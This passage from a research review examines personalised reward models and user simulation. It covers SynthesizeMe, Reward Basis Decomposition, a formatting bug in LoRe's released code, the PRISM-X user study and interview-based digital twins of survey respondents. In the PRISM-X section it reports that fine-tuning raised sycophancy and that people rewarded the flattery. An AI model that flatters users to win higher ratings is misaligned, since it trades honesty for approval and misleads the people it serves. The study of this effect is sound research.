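Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently beats earlier ones, and other groups report gains with quite different designs. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) describe each user in words. A language model looks at pairs of responses the user has compared, guesses which one the user preferred, and explains why. The method discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses and, from the rest, keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from that set and picks the most informative past choices as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a model that judges new pairs.

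They tested this on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They kept only questions that seemed suitable for personalisation, pairs on which five AI judges disagreed, and users with at least five pairs. This left 723 PRISM users with a median of 22 pairs, from 14 different prompts. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of Meta's Llama models on the PRISM pairs. Random guessing gets 50%.

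| Predictor | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Prompted judge, demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Prompted judge, best SynthesizeMe prompt | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Trained reward model, nothing about the user | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 61.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |

SynthesizeMe improves the largest prompted judge by 3.4 points. But a reward model trained on PRISM choices, without information about who made them, beats that judge by nearly six points. Adding personas to the trained model makes it slightly worse at two sizes and slightly better at the third, but all three differences are well within the margin of error of about 1.7 points. On Chatbot Arena, personas raise the largest trained model from 71.5% to 72.2%, with a margin of error of more than five points.

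Ryan and colleagues also tested three earlier personalised reward models on PRISM, and these scored between 54% and 58%. They are harder to compare fairly with the general reward model, which could learn from many more pairs, including ones that the filters had removed. The last two rows of the table give the fair comparison, because the main difference between them is the personal information.

The prompted judge's gain might not come entirely from learning individual preferences either. At the largest size, it did best on PRISM when given only the user's past choices. With only a persona, it scored 53.8%, slightly lower than with no information about the user. A judge can learn from examples of PRISM choices what PRISM participants in general tend to like, just as the LaMP model learned about subject lines from a random email. Running the judge with another user's examples would separate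 this effect from learning the individual's preferences.

Ryan and colleagues did make such a swap to test the personas' content. They asked a model whether each persona strongly matched what a participant had said they wanted from an AI. For the largest model, the answer was yes for 56% of personas paired with their own user and 46% to 47% of those paired with a random user, so the personas do contain some information specific to the individual, but not much.

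In *P-GenRM*, the reward model writes a new persona for each situation, because someone may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. It derives a weighted list of criteria from the persona and scores both responses against them. It improved on the best earlier results by 2.31% on average. Averaging several rounds of scoring and adding scores based on the histories of similar users gave a further 3%. These gains don't clearly show that the model learned individual preferences. A better judge of general quality would also beat earlier methods, averaging reduces the noise in any judge's scores, and other users' histories help partly because people share preferences.

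### A user's own direction against someone else's

Eldagla and colleagues made the missing comparison. Their Reward Basis Decomposition uses the low-rank form but splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how the user differs from it. A penalty keeps each part from growing too large. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so the difference in accuracy between that model and the full one shows how much the personal parts contribute.

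They tested it on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a five-country dataset of people's preferences between AI responses. On both datasets, a user's own direction predicted their held-out choices about as well as another randomly chosen user's direction did. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The shared part raised accuracy on PRISM from 59.0% for a ready-made reward model to 63.3%, close to what Ryan and colleagues' general reward model achieved on their own selection of pairs. On Community Alignment, the full model beat the ready-made one by three points, all from the shared part. The shared part also worked for people whose data wasn't used in the fitting. For 60 such people, learning a personal part from 5 to 50 of their pairs never improved accuracy, and with five pairs it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points.

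A null result may only mean that the method cannot detect individual preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues first tested it on 60 artificial users who judged the same responses according to known tastes. Users disagreed about which response was better in more than a third of the pairs. Here a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points on average.

They then changed the PRISM data by choosing a direction at random, removing any existing preference along it, and inserting a strong preference that half the users held and the other half held in reverse. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Accuracy was 88% with each user's own direction and 57% with a single direction for everyone.

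### The bug behind the LoRe figures

These results conflict with the much higher accuracies reported for LoRe, the low-rank method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025. Eldagla and colleagues found the cause in LoRe's released code. The program stored each preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could get almost every pair right by choosing the response without brackets. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them did not reveal it.

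Once both responses had the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model. Eldagla and colleagues write that private correspondence with LoRe's creators indicates that the bug affected the published figures.

They corrected a second error. LoRe is supposed to keep its scales close to the direction that a ready-made reward model uses for scoring, but the released code failed to load that direction and used a column of numbers from an unrelated layer of the network instead.

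On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorised its training pairs. It fits 99.5% of them but predicts only 61% of new pairs, three points worse than the ready-made model. Reward Basis Decomposition fits 72.5% of its training pairs and predicts 67% of new ones. Any other study that used the released data preparation would need to repeat its tests.

### Why do the personal parts add so little?

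Too little data per person could explain the lack of gain on PRISM, where users had a median of 15 held-out pairs, but not on Community Alignment, where the median was 225 and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even among the 141 users with at least 200. The planted preference shows that 15 pairs can be enough, although it was an easy case, with a strong preference and only two kinds of user. A weaker taste that varied from person to person would need more data. In Ryan and colleagues' Chatbot Arena tests, each additional pair per user raised the prompted judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points. The variety of pairs may matter more than their number, since 15 Chatbot Arena pairs may cover 15 subjects, while a PRISM user's pairs come from about six conversations.

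The PRISM result cannot be due to too few test pairs. Eldagla and colleagues scored 15,754 held-out pairs, so the standard error is about 0.4 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same turn are related. An average advantage of two or three points would have been hard to miss.

Noisy ratings could hide part of one predictor's advantage over another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a slider is demanding and adds noise, and repeated PRISM ratings sometimes disagree. If noise reverses a share f of choices at random, it multiplies the difference in accuracy between any two predictors by 1 − 2f. If it reversed a quarter of the choices, a real advantage of 10 points would appear as five.

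The amount of noise is also limited. No predictor can be right more than 1 − f of the time, and the shared direction is right 63% of the time on PRISM, so f is at most about 0.37. If f were that high, a 10-point advantage would shrink to 2.6 points, but the shared direction would already predict every choice that was not noise, leaving no individual taste to find. Noise in the held-out choices therefore cannot hide a large advantage. Noise in the training pairs also makes each person's weights harder to learn, especially when there are few pairs.

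Perhaps people mostly agree. PRISM can't be used to test this directly, because participants wrote their own prompts and seldom rated the same responses. Kirk and colleagues found some groups of people who had asked the same thing, such as whether God exists, and their preferences still differed. Ryan and colleagues filtered out the pairs on which AI judges agreed, which are probably the pairs with an obvious winner, but personas still added nothing measurable to the trained reward model on the remaining pairs. Agreement would explain why the model's accuracy comes entirely from the part shared across people, but accuracies of 63% to 67% leave a third or more of the choices unexplained. Those choices must involve noise, individual taste, or shared tastes that the reward model has not captured.

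The form of the model could also be wrong. Reward Basis Decomposition gives each person one fixed direction, for every subject, in the embeddings of a single reward model with 8 billion parameters. It would miss someone who likes blunt answers about politics and gentle ones about family, unless the embeddings happened to combine tone with topic. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to what this method can recover from these data. SynthesizeMe avoids the restriction by describing people in words, but it too adds almost nothing to a trained general model. The wrong form is a less likely explanation when two such different methods reach the same result. P-GenRM, which adapts to the situation, is the best candidate for an exception, and scoring its users with only other people's histories would test whether it is one.

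The evidence best fits the view that PRISM participants' individual tastes are real but small compared with the tastes they share, at least for responses of 50 words. Those responses left people little room to differ over length, detail or structure, which are among the first things a user might ask an assistant to change. LaMP's film-tagging task shows that a person's history can help prediction when people's habits differ more. Offline accuracy only indirectly measures whether personalisation is worth having, and researchers have since brought PRISM participants back for a more direct test.

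## Do people prefer a model fitted to their own ratings, and can simulated users judge for them?

In September 2025, nearly two years after rating AI responses for PRISM, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to try models trained on those ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each participant talk to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers then repeated the experiment using OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate each participant.

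### Four models and a training objective

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The pooled model was the same Llama, trained further on all the PRISM choices together. The personal model had similar training but also learned an embedding for each user. The prompted model had no extra training, only a description of the user in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant an 8B or a 70B Llama as the prompted model. They also assigned each participant either a short demographic description or a longer one with the person's own instructions for an AI and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices.

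The pooled model learned by direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of responses people preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected, relative to the original model. The personal model uses a version of this with a user u in the formula. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the margin is

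m(u) = β × [log(π(y₁|x,u) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x,u) ÷ π₀(y₂|x))].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The Bradley-Terry formula, with this margin in place of the difference between two rewards, gives P(u), the predicted chance of the person's actual choice. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.5. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.69 and the predicted chance is 67%. With a larger β, the predicted chance would reach 67% after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to the original.

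Training then minimises the average, over all the pairs, of

loss = −α log P(u) − (1 − α) log P(u₀).

The term with P(u) fits the choice using that person's embedding. The term with P(u₀) fits the same choice using a generic embedding that everyone shares, so the model also learns what people have in common. With α at 0.5, the two terms count equally.

Each user's embedding is a set of ten "soft tokens", lists of numbers placed in front of the prompt as if they were words. The embedding is a weighted mix of ten shared embeddings, so the model learns only ten weights per person, much like the low-rank reward models that Eldagla and colleagues tested on PRISM.

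### Which model did people prefer?

Each participant completed four trials. Three used the same kinds of topic as the original study, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each trial they typed one opening message, saw a response from each of four models and picked the one they liked most. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

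| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response chosen | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly bid, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one. The personal model's lead over the pooled model was much smaller, at 1.46 rating points. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points, even after adjusting for the model, the topic and each person's usual level. In head-to-head comparisons of the final rankings, the personal model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

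After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap is statistically significant for ratings (p = 0.035), narrowly non-significant for first choices (p = 0.054) and bids (p = 0.052), and far from significant for first places in the ranking (p = 0.31). All four gaps are in the same direction, but the measures are far from independent because the same people produced them in the same session. The ten-cent gap in bids deserves the least weight. The rules gave people a reason to bid honestly, since anyone who bid enough would pay only the cost price, but participants learned at the end that nobody could buy a subscription.

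Fitting a model to a person's own ratings probably gives a small real advantage. The pooled model, which isn't fitted to the individual, achieves about three-quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings over the generic model, so individual data accounts for at most about a quarter. The true share may be smaller, because the personal model also differs from the pooled one in its soft tokens and training objective. Having participants rate the personal model with another participant's embedding would have isolated the effect of individual data, as the random-user comparison did for reward models.

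### Longer and more flattering responses

All the models were instructed to stay near 50 words, but the fine-tuned models wrote more. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted model. With other traits held constant, each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%.

Adjusting for length shrinks most of the differences. On first choices, the odds relative to the generic model fall from 1.46 to 1.14 for the personal model and from 1.31 to 1.02 for the pooled one. On first places in the ranking, the adjusted odds are 1.19 for both. The rating gap between the personal and pooled models falls by half, to about 0.7 points. Kirk and colleagues take the personal model's remaining lead over the generic model as a sign that individual tailoring helps beyond length. But the pooled model also keeps a lead on rankings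 and ratings, so most of the remaining advantage cannot be due to individual data.

The adjustment can also remove too much. Some people want longer answers, and a personal model should get credit for learning this. In the full conversations, people may have talked longer with models they already liked. The first responses avoid this problem of conversation length, and there the personal model keeps a slight edge after the adjustment, though the two estimates overlap considerably.

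Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, score the transcripts from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and too-ready agreement) by 0.50 points, behaving like a friend by 0.63, and giving specific rather than generic answers by 0.46. With length held constant, people gave ratings 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 higher for friendliness and 4.9 higher for specificity. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that fine-tuned models gained about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from friendliness. These estimates are rough because nobody varied the traits experimentally. The personal model scored highest on all three traits, so part of its small lead may come from having more of the traits that nearly everyone rewards.

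### Why was the personal advantage so small?

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be somewhat personal. For example, people who ask about religion may have different tastes from people who ask for recipes, and a model can learn to answer each kind of question differently without information about who is asking. If returning participants raised the same subjects as before, the pooled model would suit them.

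The emotional wellbeing trial tests this idea because its subject was new. The pooled model should lose that benefit on a new subject, which would widen the personal model's lead. The personal model led by about 1.6 rating points on emotional wellbeing and 1.4 on the familiar subjects. That difference is too small to support the idea, although a real difference of two or three points could have gone undetected.

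The simpler explanation is that shared tastes outweigh individual ones, which also fits the earlier results from the PRISM reward models. But *PRISM-X* tests one method on one small model, so another method or a dataset with more ratings per person could show a larger advantage.

The prompted model's low ratings are weaker evidence against profiles than they seem. Participants were split at random between an 8B and a 70B version, and the 70B version was rated 6 points lower. The average of 3.6 points below the generic model therefore implies a deficit of roughly 0.6 points for the 8B version and 6.6 for the 70B version. Adding a profile to the generic 8B model thus made little difference, and without a generic 70B model for comparison, we can't tell whether the profile or the larger model caused the 70B version's larger deficit. Ratings hardly differed between profiles that used demographics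 and those that used the richer summary. Kirk and colleagues don't consider these prompts competitive with personalisation in leading commercial systems.

Even with newer models, however, profiles do not reliably produce answers that people prefer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts about real users that human annotators had judged relevant to the question. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones, though this is weaker evidence than users' own ratings because they were judging for other people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people asked their own questions and judged answers that drew on their stored memories. They did not consistently prefer those answers either, and they liked heavier personalisation less. *Tailored to you*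 (2026) followed people over several sessions, and they found chatbots personalised from a survey or a memory no more competent or appropriate than an unpersonalised one.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues created a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4o the person's demographics, self-description and written instructions for an AI. In one version, the twin read the four transcripts from the person's trial and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with all four models, on the same assigned theme and for the same number of turns, and then ranked them. The researchers compared the rankings on 1,855 trials from 497 people.

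Across all trials combined, the twins' judgments closely matched people's. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall strength from the human rankings and from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 for the twins that read transcripts and 0.98 for those that held conversations. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models when two are clearly better than the others. The twins that held conversations ranked all four models in the same order as people did, while those that read transcripts swapped the personal and pooled models, which were nearly tied in the human rankings.

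The main score for individual rankings is Kendall's τ. It is the share of the six pairs of models that the twin orders the same way as the person, minus the share it reverses. Random rankings average 0, and identical rankings score 1.

Chance is too low a baseline here because people partly agreed about which models were better. A stronger baseline is a predictor that gives everyone the same ranking, with the personal model first, then pooled, generic and prompted. Its score follows from the published win rates. People preferred the personal model to the pooled one 51% of the time, to the generic one 59% and to the prompted one 65%. They preferred the pooled model to the generic one 58% of the time and to the prompted one 64%, and they preferred the generic model to the prompted one 57% of the time. On average, the fixed ranking gets 59% of pairs right and 41% wrong, so its τ is 0.18. The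 odds in the earlier table imply that it would also name the person's favourite in about a third of trials.

| Predictor of a person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Same average ranking for everyone | 0.18 | about 33% |
| Twin that read the person's transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

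The twin that held its own conversations did no better than the fixed average ranking at identifying favourites, and worse at ordering the models. The twin that read the transcripts beat that ranking on both, but closed only about a fifth of the gap to the person's own consistency on favourites and a tenth on τ. The ranking had the advantage of using the models' identities, while the twins were given only anonymous transcripts. Running GPT-4o on the same transcripts without a profile would show how much of its 40.1% came from the profile and how much from recognising responses that most people like.

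The bottom row of the table measures how well participants' rankings of the four conversations agree with the ratings they gave a few minutes later in the same session. A real retest, with participants ranking the same transcripts weeks later without the help of memory or the same mood, would probably show less agreement, which would make the twins look somewhat better by comparison.

The standard of 0.57 is especially demanding for twins that held their own conversations, because these twins judged different responses from the ones the person had seen. A fair comparison would need a second set of conversations between the same person and the same four models, which Kirk and colleagues did not collect. When they started the twin's conversations with the person's real opening message, the scores hardly changed.

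### Position bias

Twins can get the overall order of the models right but individual rankings wrong, partly because some of their errors cancel out. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the four models in every trial, so an unbiased judge would rank the model in each position best 25% of the time. People came close, slightly favoring the last position (28.6%). Twins reading transcripts ranked the model in the first position best in 33.8% of trials and the one in the last position best in 15.0%. For twins that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly over the four models, so it hardly affects the totals, but it still distorts each individual ranking.

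Position bias has persisted since GPT-4o. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve AI judges compared pairs of responses in both orders and kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time. They chose the first response both times for 15.0% of pairs, and the second both times for 4.2%. The direction of the bias can change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but leaned towards the later option on a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). On those summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned the same way much more strongly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias.

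In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little position bias when choosing from randomly ordered lists. Because the bias depends on the model and task, a researcher has to measure it for the ones being used, or have the twin judge every trial in several orders and average the results. Averaging would remove the noise from position, but it would not supply missing knowledge of the person.

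### Conversations that people would not have had

The twins also talked differently from real people. They favoured familiar debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK or very recent news. The twins' conversations were far more similar to one another than people's were, most of all on emotional wellbeing. On ten-point scales, GPT-5.4 rated the twins 3.4 for sycophancy towards the assistant and people 1.2. For naturalness, it rated the twins 2.3 and people 7.3. The twins often repeated their profiles almost word for word.

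As a result, the tested models gave twins more specific, more opinionated and more sycophantic responses than they gave people. The fine-tuned models tended to flatter more when a real user became more flattering, but to flatter less when a twin did. A developer who tested only with twins could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

### Do newer simulators do better?

GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, and Kirk and colleagues present their results as a test of the common approach rather than the best available one. They point to a more advanced method, *HumanLM* (2026), which trains a simulator to infer a user's underlying stance and emotions before it writes. In its live test, 111 people wrote replies to an online post and then scored how closely simulated replies resembled their own.

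*MIMESIS* (2026) compared simulated users with 128 real users from PRISM over 880 turns of conversation. It scored how well the simulated messages matched the real users' style, the information they gave, and how they answered clarifying questions and reacted to errors. Its 9B simulator, trained for this task, scored 80.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.7 without such training. Both imitated users' messages well, but the test did not measure whether they could predict which response each user would prefer.

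A simulator can get better at writing like a user without getting better at predicting how that user will react. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave simulators examples of a user's own earlier messages. With these examples, 11 of 12 models wrote messages more similar to the user's real ones, but only three of the ten models with complete results got better at predicting the user's reactions, and prediction got slightly worse on average.

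Newer simulators still give useful rankings of whole models. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle users' emotions. Two simulators each gave their own model a higher score than the other simulator did. With each simulator's scores for its own model left out, their rankings correlated 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may agree by sharing an error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out.

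High agreement between an AI judge and human annotators can also mislead. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (2026), a judge matched the majority verdict of graduate students in 90% of comparisons about which response better suited a user. But the judge and the students had read the same profile, and none of them was the user. When the 87 people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, they favoured the personalised answers less often than existing AI evaluators did. A reward model trained on some participants' verdicts predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of others. It wasn't trained on those other people's choices, so much of what makes personalisation welcome must be common to many users.

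## How closely do agents built from two-hour interviews match the people interviewed?

The simulated PRISM participants were based on short profiles and, at best, guessed what each person liked only slightly better than a fixed ranking did. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (November 2024), Park, Zou and colleagues instead gave the model the transcript of a two-hour interview about each person's life. They reported that the resulting agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the researchers reran the study with a much stronger model. Predictions of attitudes improved, but interviews no longer had an advantage over surveys, and predictions of choices in economic games were no better than predicting the average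 choice.

### The interview and the tests

A recruitment firm found the participants through an online panel in mid-2024, using quotas so that they would roughly resemble the US adult population. Each person talked aloud with an AI interviewer that followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview a cross-section of Americans. The script starts with the person's life story and then covers family, work, health, politics, policing, religion and money. Park and colleagues chose it because other researchers had written it, so nobody could have designed its questions to suit the tests.

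The script had 99 items, most of them with a time limit. After each answer, GPT-4o either generated a follow-up question or moved on, based on notes about what the person had said so far. Each interview included about 82 follow-ups, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), played five economic games for money and completed the Big Five Inventory, a 44-statement personality questionnaire. They also took part in five psychology experiments, which test average effects rather than individual predictions. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and 1,052 people finished both rounds.

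The researchers created each twin by putting the person's whole interview transcript into the prompt and telling the model to answer exactly as that person would, with up to four questions at a time. They compared these interview twins with twins based on five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and ideology), a participant's one-paragraph self-description, the participant's other survey answers, or those survey answers and the interview together.

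### From 85% to a share of the gap

The 2024 agents used GPT-4o and matched 68.85% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS). When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The agents were therefore 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers (68.85 ÷ 81.25). Agents given only demographic facts reached 71% on the same measure, so the interview helped.

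Some of those 177 GSS questions required almost no prediction because the interviewer had already asked about the same things, such as whether people were born in the United States, what religion they identified with and whether their mother had worked while they were growing up. For the revision, Park and colleagues compared every GSS question with every interview question and removed 27 near-duplicates. Given the interviews, Claude Opus 5.5, the model in the revised study, matches 72.4% of answers on all 177 questions, but 69.4% on the remaining 150.

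The table gives both models' results on those 150 questions, where the most common answer matches 59.3% of responses.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Opus 5.5 accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | −15% | 60.4% | 5% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | −15% | 59.7% | 2% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 28% | 69.3% | 50% |
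| Interview | 65.6% | 31% | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 45% | 72.8% | 67% |
| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 79.5% | 100% |

GPT-4o's predictions from demographic facts were less accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Opus 5.5 with demographic facts beats that baseline by only about one point. An interview adds ten points to the baseline, half of what the person's own earlier answers would add. The interview and survey together add two-thirds of what those earlier answers would.

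Normalised accuracy makes these differences look smaller, since just giving the most common answer scores 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5). People quote several normalised figures from this study. *Synthetic Personalities*, for example, quotes 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys, which match GPT-4o's scores on the 150 questions.

The revised study also reports between-person correlations, which for interview twins average 0.57 on questions with ordered options and 0.65 on yes/no questions, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 for people's retests. The twins' answers therefore do reflect differences between people. These correlations are latent, meaning they estimate how closely the underlying opinions would agree if people could answer on a continuous scale. They are usually higher than ordinary correlations between the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the ordinary correlations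 in other twin studies.

### Why the advantage of interviews disappeared

In 2024, Park and colleagues concluded that interviews inform a model better and more efficiently than surveys do. Their survey-based agents had a normalised accuracy of 76% on the GSS, nine points below the interview agents. In the revised study, the two types of agent differed by 0.15 points in raw accuracy.

A likely reason for the difference is how much related information each kind of agent had. The 2024 survey agents, which the researchers tested on only 100 people, weren't given any answers in the same category as the question they had to predict. The interview agents kept whatever the person had said about that subject, including direct answers to the 27 overlapping questions. The stronger model isn't the reason, because GPT-4o also gives a near-tie on the revised test.

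The revised test removes those 27 questions and withholds only the survey answer that the twin has to predict, so the survey twins can use answers to some very similar questions. For example, a twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage has the same person's answer about sex between teenagers. The new comparison may therefore favour surveys as much as the old one favoured interviews. The near-tie is a fair guide for researchers filling in a missing answer in a survey that covers the topic, but the 2024 comparison is arguably closer to the task of predicting answers on a topic the survey does not cover.

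Survey twins may also score higher because people gave the persona answers and the held-out answers in the same round, so a passing mood could affect both. When the researchers scored the twins against the retest answers, accuracy fell to 67.7% for survey twins and 68.5% for interview twins. Interview twins were then ahead by 0.85 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.13.

A lead of that size is real but hardly matters in practice, because the median participant finished the first round of surveys in 55 minutes, less than half the length of the interview. A better reason to interview people is that interviews provide information the surveys don't, since adding the interview to the survey answers raises accuracy by 3.5 points.

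### The person or a generic respondent?

A twin can be right about someone just because that person gives the usual answers. To test for this, Park and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 200 times without any information about the respondent. It gave nearly the same answers each time, and on 83% of the questions all 200 were identical. They then checked whether each twin agreed more often with its own person or with these generic answers.

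Twins built from interviews, survey answers or both matched their person on 70% to 73% of questions and the generic respondent on 64% to 67%. When a twin's answer differed from the generic respondent's, it matched the person's 62% to 67% of the time, while the generic answer matched in at most a quarter of those cases. Twins built from demographic facts matched the generic respondent on 75% of questions but their own person on only 61%.

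A harder test compares each twin with a demographic twin instead of the generic respondent. The demographic twin gives the answers the model expects from someone of the same age, gender, race, party and ideology. Interview twins agreed with the demographic twin on 72% of questions and with the real person on 69%. Only twins given both the interview and the survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the demographic twin (69%). People's own retest answers matched their demographic twin only 60% of the time, so even with a two-hour interview, the model makes people seem more typical of their demographic group than they are.

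### How much of the answer is in the transcript?

Interview twins could do well by looking up answers in the transcript, inferring them from related remarks, or forming a broader impression of the person. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and label whether each transcript stated or implied the person's answer to each of the 150 questions. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and either stated or implied it for 41.4%.

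Some of the model's inferences are close to deduction. For example, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. Other inferences depend on a person's general outlook, as when the model infers a view of the death penalty from someone saying they are very progressive on almost everything.

Transcripts contain far more about people's lives than about their opinions:

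| Kind of question | Answer stated | Answer stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Looking up answers stated in the transcript explains part of the interview twins' gain, but probably less than half. If a twin gets every stated answer right, and the most common answer is right as often on those questions as on the others, stated answers contribute 10.5% × (100% − 59.3%), or about four of the ten points that interviews add. On questions where the transcript neither states nor clearly implies an answer, interview twins still beat demographic twins by five points.

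The transcripts may contain more clues about that last group of questions than the label suggests. Opus 5.5 both made the predictions and labelled the transcripts, and a model can use a clue when predicting that it would label too faint to support a reasonable inference. However, an earlier analysis with GPT-4o points in the same direction. When the researchers dropped the 80 questions that the transcripts were most likely to answer directly, the interview agents' normalised accuracy was still 79%, against 71% for demographic agents.

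The same labelling helps explain why survey answers work as well as an interview for predicting a person's answers. A person's other survey answers state only 5.5% of the answers to be predicted, nearly all through conditional or near-duplicate questions, but they state or imply 54.8%. So a survey states fewer of the answers than an interview does but provides more information from which to infer them.

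### Accuracy across groups

The 2024 version reported that interviews made the agents fairer. The difference in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 12.4 points for agents built from demographics to 7.9 for agents built from interviews. The difference between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1. The revised results are more mixed. The table shows the difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points.

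| Grouping | Demographics | Interview | Survey | Both | Own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Interviews now reduce the gap by education, but their effect on the ideological gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Survey answers reduce both gaps. The racial gap is smallest for the demographic twins and largest for the interview twins. Interviews must still have raised accuracy for each of the three racial groups in the analysis (white, Black and other), because the average gain of nine points is much larger than any of the racial gaps.

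The last column matters because some groups are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model. The twins' predictions were among the least accurate for people without a high school degree, people with household incomes below $10,000 and political moderates, who also changed their answers most between the two rounds. When the twins have both sources of information, their gaps are no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. It would be odd to aim for a gap of zero if that required the model to predict undecided moderates as accurately as committed partisans.

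### Personality

On the Big Five Inventory, people rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 44 statements, and averaging the ratings for each trait gives five scores: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues measured the twins' accuracy by their average error on these scores and by a correlation across each person's five scores.

| Information in the prompt | Average error (points) | Correlation within each person |
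|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Short self-description | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Interview | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survey answers | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Person's own retest | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The correlations are high partly because most people rate themselves in similar ways, for example as more agreeable than neurotic. Even a twin given five demographic facts reaches 0.73. The between-person correlation is only 0.56 for interview twins, averaged over the five traits, and 0.86 for people's retests. By the formula for stable variance, interview twins explain about 36% (0.56² ÷ 0.86) of the lasting differences between people.

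Demographic twins are the closest available substitute for an average-answer baseline here, because their trait scores vary less than half as much as people's do. Agents built from interviews close 23% of the gap between the twins' error and the error when people retake the test themselves. Agents built from survey answers close 44%, and agents built from both close 52%.

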